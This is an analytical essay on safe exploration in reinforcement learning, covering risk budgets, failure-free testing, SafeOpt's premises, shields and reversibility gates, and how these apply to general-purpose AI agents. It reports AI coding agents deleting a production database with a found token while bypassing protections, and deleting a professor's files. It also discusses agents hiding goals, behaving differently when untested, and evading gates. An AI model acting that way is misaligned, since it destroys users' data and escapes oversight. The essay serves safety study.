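A total risk budget of 5%, split evenly over 1,000 trials, allows 0.005% per trial. If nobody knows how long the run will last, trial *t* can use 6/(π²*t*²) of the budget. The allowed risk is then 3% on the first trial, 0.03% on the tenth and 0.000003% on the thousandth, and the total never exceeds 5%.

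The bound holds even if the failures are related. It is nearly exact when they are independent, since 1,000 risks of 0.005% combine to 4.9%, compared with a bound of 5%. But if one hidden fault would cause all the failures, the true total could be as low as 0.005%, and the learner would be far more cautious than necessary.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sum for a learner that updates its policy *K* times. Before each update, the learner runs the current policy for *N* episodes to estimate, for example, how often it crashes. With probability at least 1 − *K*δ, every policy stays within the permitted crash rate, apart from a margin for estimation error. With 1,000 updates and δ = 0.05, this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for the whole run requires δ = 0.00005.

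Part of the formula for *N*, which concerns the crash rate alone, is

*N* ≥ 2 · log(4/δ)/ε²,

where ε is the permitted sampling error. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 multiplies this number by only 2.6. Accuracy is much more expensive. Estimating the crash rate to within one percentage point takes about 226,000 episodes per update, or 226 million over 1,000 updates. If the permitted crash rate is 1%, the learner could crash over two million times without breaking the rule.

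Such a guarantee is useful in a simulator, where Mestres and colleagues trained policies before transferring them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the theory's assumptions.

### Why a clean record proves so little

It takes many safe trials to show that a risk is small. If a machine's true risk of failure per trial is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper limit on the risk after *n* such trials is therefore about 3/*n*. After the drone's 30 safe trials, the exact limit is still 9.5%. Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

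A machine that only just meets this target, with a true risk of exactly one in a million, has a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without failing. When failure is final, the test would therefore probably destroy it. A machine needs a risk below about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance of passing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no earlier knowledge who sees a program run for *t* hours without failure should expect an even chance that it fails within the next *t* hours. If the observer wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000, nearly all the confidence must come from beliefs held before the test.

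Proof can replace some testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. If a computer can prove that a program is correct for all but one in a thousand of the inputs it will receive, three million such runs on the remaining inputs are enough. The calculation assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs in use.

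An exploring learner deliberately moves to new settings, so its harmless trials at old settings are not a random sample of the trials to come. Trials may also resemble each other so closely that later ones add almost no information. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a few early failures can help an assessor by showing that the trials do not all have to turn out the same way, but this evidence is unavailable when the first harmful failure is final.

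### Why one in a million is cheap on paper

In a theorem, by contrast, a much smaller failure probability δ requires only slightly wider confidence intervals. The later formula for SafeOpt's intervals contains δ only as log(1/δ), under a square root. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.000001 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8. With *B* = 1, *R* = 0.1 and an information gain of 10, the interval grows from 1.53 to 1.70 standard deviations on either side. An interval 11% wider thus lowers the stated failure probability by a factor of 50,000. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) has the same logarithm in a guarantee that covers several safety measures at once, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall.

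The logarithm comes from the theorem's assumption that extreme noise is at least as rare as in a normal distribution. An operator could not confirm this by testing, because showing from readings alone that some extreme value occurs less than once in a million times would require about three million readings.

Lowering δ can't restore the safety guarantee if *B* is too low. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives a version of SafeOpt's theorem for noise-free observations that doesn't use δ at all, and it still relies on *B*: every trial is certain to be safe if *B* is correct.

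### The risk outside the stated probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the total risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*).

Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

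To apply this to SafeOpt, an engineer needs the chance that the norm bound *B* is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini offer a rough way to estimate it from past projects. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(*n* + 2). If an engineer's way of choosing *B* was right on all ten earlier machines, the chance that it is wrong on the next one is 1/12, or about 8%.

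Suppose a bound that is too low leads to an unsafe trial in 0.86% of runs, the average in one of Fiedler and colleagues' experiments. The wrong bound then adds a risk of about one in 1,400. If the theorem's stated risk is one in a million, the total risk is about 700 times higher, and lowering the stated risk to one in a billion barely changes the total. The failure rate was 13.4% on the function with the most failures in that experiment, which would make the total risk 1.1%.

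These figures are only illustrative, but the usual guarantees omit this term. *PACSBO* (2024) and the later algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues reduce the gap but do not close it. The later algorithm's 89.1% guarantee includes the chance of underestimating the norm.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument behind it should generally raise the estimate, even though the true risk could also be lower. They support their estimate of how often arguments fail with a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

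Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who can't say how bad things would be if a claim were false. If the claim is a failure probability of at most *y*, and the expert's doubt about it is *x*, the worst case for the next use is

*x* + *y* − *xy*.

The resulting probability of failure is always at least as large as the expert's doubt about the claim. To justify a total probability of one in a thousand from a claim of one in ten thousand, the expert must be 99.91% confident in the claim.

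Successful use quickly lowers the worst-case probability of failure. With 99% confidence that the probability of failure per use is at most 0.0005, the worst case is 0.0105 before any test and 0.00057 after 50 successes, because a grossly unsafe system would probably have failed by then. But the first use still carries the higher risk, and the calculation assumes repeated use under the same conditions, so it does not apply to a learner that keeps trying new settings.

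Uncertainty about an assumption also adds up differently from independent risks on each trial. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a kernel is so wrong that the first trial will destroy the machine, and no risk otherwise. The machine has a 99% chance of surviving 100 trials. Treating the 1% as an independent risk on every trial would give 37%. Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying a conservative figure in this way. The same uncertainty is more serious for a fleet, because 100 drones with the same wrong kernel could all crash together.

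### Accepting a small risk or refusing it

Those who accept a small stated risk argue that a learner can't learn anything if it refuses all risk. With normally distributed noise, no number of readings can prove that an untried setting is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover could not explore at all when it was required to have a 100% chance of returning. Avoiding a new system can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk to patients.

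Aviation sets explicit limits of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for critical aircraft systems. They do not consider this unreasonable, even though a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate. The airline industry can survive the loss of an aircraft, however terrible, and learn from it, so the comparison is much weaker for a harm that would leave nobody able to learn.

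*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead studies problems in which the learner must meet its constraints with probability one, even during training. But a proof that it will do so holds only if its premises are true. Ord and colleagues point out that a report calling a catastrophe impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, a shield with a proven risk of zero and an algorithm with a proven risk of one in a million are about equally safe.

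An agent can abstain or ask a mentor without assuming anything about untried actions, but doing so may still carry some risk. If a factory has run a machine at its usual setting every day for ten years without an accident, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one in 1,200 on the daily risk. A new trial should be judged by how much risk it adds to that of the usual setting.

A second safeguard can reduce the doubt if it depends on different assumptions. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, experts could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system for which engineers could make a stronger claim. A designer could likewise put a shield around SafeOpt. If each has a 1%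 chance of depending on a false assumption, and these chances are independent, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. If both depend on the same sensor or simulator, the shield may add almost no protection. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

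It is reasonable to accept a small total risk in order to learn if the owner can bear the harm, such as the loss of one drone, and the risk estimate includes the chance that its assumptions are wrong. The designer can set a limit on risk for the whole run and stop exploring when the learner reaches it. When nobody could bear the harm, the chance that the assumptions are wrong usually exceeds any acceptable limit before the first trial, and a smaller δ does not reduce it. The case for abstaining or asking someone who knows is then much stronger.

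## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the agent encountered mismatched login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting the database, without asking for confirmation.

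Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account, and used it to send a delete request to Railway's programming interface (API). Customers who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API carried out deletions immediately. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the deletion, PocketOS's founder confirmed that the data had been recovered.

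Tom's Hardware reported a smaller case in November 2026 in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. Renumbering pages requires permission to change files, and a program with that permission can usually delete them too. Baude could recover the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

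Both deletions were errors in deployment, not experiments, so a rule for choosing informative trials would not have applied. But each agent took a step that nobody had tested in that situation, and the premises of the safety theorems are about what someone must know to judge such a step beforehand.

### The premises, one at a time

SafeOpt and the mentor theorems need a distance under which similar actions have similar effects. The number of characters that differ between two commands is not such a distance. On a Unix computer, `rm -r notes/old` deletes one subfolder, while `rm -r notes /old`, which has one more space, deletes the whole notes folder. Suppose deleting the subfolder is a loss of 1 and deleting the whole folder is a loss of 10,000. The Lipschitz constant *L* is then at least 9,999 per character, so a command with a safety margin of 6 certifies only commands within 0.0006 of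 a character. Every other command differs by at least one character, so none is certified.

Requests to Railway's API have the same problem. A request to delete a test database and a request to delete the real one may differ only in an identifier. Abdelwahab notes that people know the difference between "production" and "staging" (a copy for testing) even when the API treats them the same. A better distance measure would compare what two commands affect, but building one requires knowing which files and databases matter, which is already much of what a model of the dangers would contain.

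A seed set is easier to supply, because many tools only read. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that agents use to operate other software, and its draft ratings class 333 of them as changing nothing. But a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may call a function that changes data. Reading can also make new actions available to an agent, whereas a SafeOpt trial never adds new settings to the machine. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because it had found the token on disk.

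The harm from an action is often hidden when the agent acts. An agent that sends a message to the wrong person may never learn whether that person read it. People can misjudge the damage too. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website made the backups look unavailable, although the data were still recoverable.

A shield works only if every command to the system passes through it. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations for the user to review, but the PocketOS agent bypassed such protections by calling the API directly. Written instructions did not stop it either. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion is good evidence that telling an agent not to do something is different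 from having a program prevent it.

The premise that a mentor can help fails here because there is too little time. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had almost no chance to step in. A mentor helps only if the agent waits for an answer or is made to wait. Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and may make things worse, but gives no figures for this.

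### Making actions reversible

Another response is to change the tools so that fewer mistakes are final. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. This gives agents a way back without requiring a Lipschitz constant or an available mentor, as long as somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours.

Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling every tool with one of five classes. R0 changes nothing. R1 means that the user can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 that a limited difference remains which the user accepts. By default, a destructive operation inside a closed system goes into R3. R4 includes delivering content to outsiders, and any call the classifier doesn't recognize. Exact restoration has three requirements:

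- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The user can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second of these, since the customer depended on Railway to recover the data.

A program called a gate then asks for approval before any call in R2 or above. It also tracks the session, and once the agent has read data, any call that could send information out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

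Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the gate would have required a person's approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The gate would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. The other 11 were visits to web pages, which the gate treats as possible leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Because these were recordings, they don't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

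At 1.57 approval requests per harmless run, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would have to answer about 1,570 requests, which would take 13 hours at 30 seconds each. Somebody who approves hundreds of harmless requests in a row may well stop reading them.

The labels are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Experiments showed why a label can mislead. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but erased what a colleague had written since. Undoing a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, did not restore everything if a merge had been in progress.

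*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent's action can be undone before allowing it. A person first records which tools undo which others, and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call that changes data, POLAR searches these records for a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The score is the confidence that the person assigned to the step, reduced by the loss if the undo is only partial. For example, if cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.95 and a fee that counts as a 20% loss (invented numbers), it scores 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.76. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if this is below 0.80.

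Judging a sequence by its weakest step ignores how risks add up. The scores are not probabilities, but if each of ten undo steps had an independent 85% chance of working, the whole sequence would work only about 20% of the time, even though its weakest step would still pass.

POLAR was tested on simulated customer-service tasks with six language models in three industries, and it raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 model-industry combinations. The gains were largest for four of the weaker models on airline tasks, at 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. One model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues stress that reward does not directly measure prevented harm, so the results mainly show how much the gate reduces task performance. The results fit Ray and colleagues' earlier objection that a ban on irreversible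 actions also forbids the good ones.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the request while the agent is working. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those whose effects a further action can make acceptable, and those that are irreversible. Suppose an agent planning an event spends four steps on research, books a hall in step 5 and has reached step 9 when the user moves the event to another city. Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and either is irreversible or needs a further action to make its effects acceptable. Here that action is the booking. The algorithm keeps the first four steps, undoes or compensates for the rest, and plans again from there.

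In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this approach matched the quality of starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can label real tools correctly. Zhai and colleagues also prove that if an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can satisfy that request in full. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that a better planner can't help, so developers should change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

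None of the three approaches can undo what an action has revealed to other people. Restoring a file from a backup, for example, doesn't make a stranger forget its contents. The classifications also disagree about sending an ordinary email. Zhai and colleagues treat it as an action that a correction can make acceptable, while Waghmare and Sufi put delivery to outsiders in R4, and POLAR gives every external side effect a score of 0. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but the stricter label is right if it contained a password or a patient's diagnosis. The class therefore depends on the content as well as the tool.

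### Accidents in training and exploration the agent chooses

After OpenAI released Safety Gym, alignment researchers and one of its developers debated online what safe exploration should mean for more capable systems. One researcher objected to defining it as avoiding accidental mistakes. If an accident is any failure the engineer didn't intend, the definition covers most of AI safety. If an accident is instead the system's failure to achieve its own goals, preventing accidents only makes the system more capable.

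The researcher proposed separating two kinds of exploration. In the first, an agent explores to earn reward in the current episode, such as by looking around a maze for the exit. In the second, the training algorithm makes the agent try actions that lower its reward now but provide data for later episodes. On this view, work like Safety Gym is meant to make the second kind less harmful.

A second researcher defended the engineer's point of view, which makes good sense for a self-driving car that must learn without a single collision. Shields and similar methods work by using what the engineer knows. The Safety Gym developer largely agreed with the proposed distinction but expected it to fade, because people learn without episodes and future systems probably will too. The developer also expected harm to vary continuously in severity, from crashes down to minor harm such as a movement that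 wears out a robot arm faster, and thought that, for now, learning from fewer trials also makes learning safer.

The first researcher replied that the distinction would still hold without episodes, as a distinction between exploration that training rewards and exploration that it doesn't. An agent with its own goal will explore where this serves the goal, but it has no reason to try things that would show its developers that the goal is wrong.

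The PocketOS deletion supports the broader definition. The agent chose the action as a step in its task, and no training algorithm was pushing it to experiment, so safer exploration during training might not have prevented the deletion. A gate on the API could have, because it checks the action regardless of the reason for it. However, gates do not correct wrong goals, which are most worrying when the agent is capable enough to find a way around the gates.

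### The first critical try

For general-purpose AI agents, the trial that must not fail may be the release itself. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people must align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try", because failure would kill everyone and leave no chance to try again. The essay argues that many of the difficulties will not show up in weaker systems, and that fast gains in capability may break several safeguards at once. It does not claim that the problem is unsolvable in principle.

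In the terms of safe exploration, each release is a trial and the earlier, harmless systems are the seed set. Yudkowsky claims that none of these systems is close enough to the dangerous one, and that nobody knows a limit *L* on how fast behaviour changes with capability. Without *L*, the step rule cannot certify any step. The seed set is also less informative than it looks, because a weak system that would seize power if it could may behave just like one that never would. A clean record is consistent with both, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

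Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people can still learn from experiments and failures before the critical try, even if that try has to succeed. If capability rises gradually, they can judge each system using evidence from one that is only slightly less capable.

Developers could then measure each system before taking the next small step, even where one large step would be reckless. This approach fails if behaviour changes abruptly, for instance when a system first becomes able to tell a test from real use. A single capability score can also hide a large step, since two systems with similar overall scores may differ greatly in how well they can break into computers.

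The reply is stronger when developers can withdraw a release. They can switch off a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall one that people have downloaded or undo what it has already done to others.

To gather evidence on the dispute, developers could predict from earlier systems, before each release, how often the new one will deceive users or exceed its permissions. They could then publish how far off they were and how much more capable the new system is. They could test many intermediate versions to see whether bad behaviour appears gradually or all at once. They could also deliberately give weak systems harmful goals, correct them, and check whether the same correction works on stronger systems. Large surprises after small increases in capability would support Yudkowsky, especially if systems behaved worse when there were signs that nobody was testing them. A long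 series of accurate predictions would support Christiano, though less decisively, because none would have been tested on a system that could do irreparable harm.
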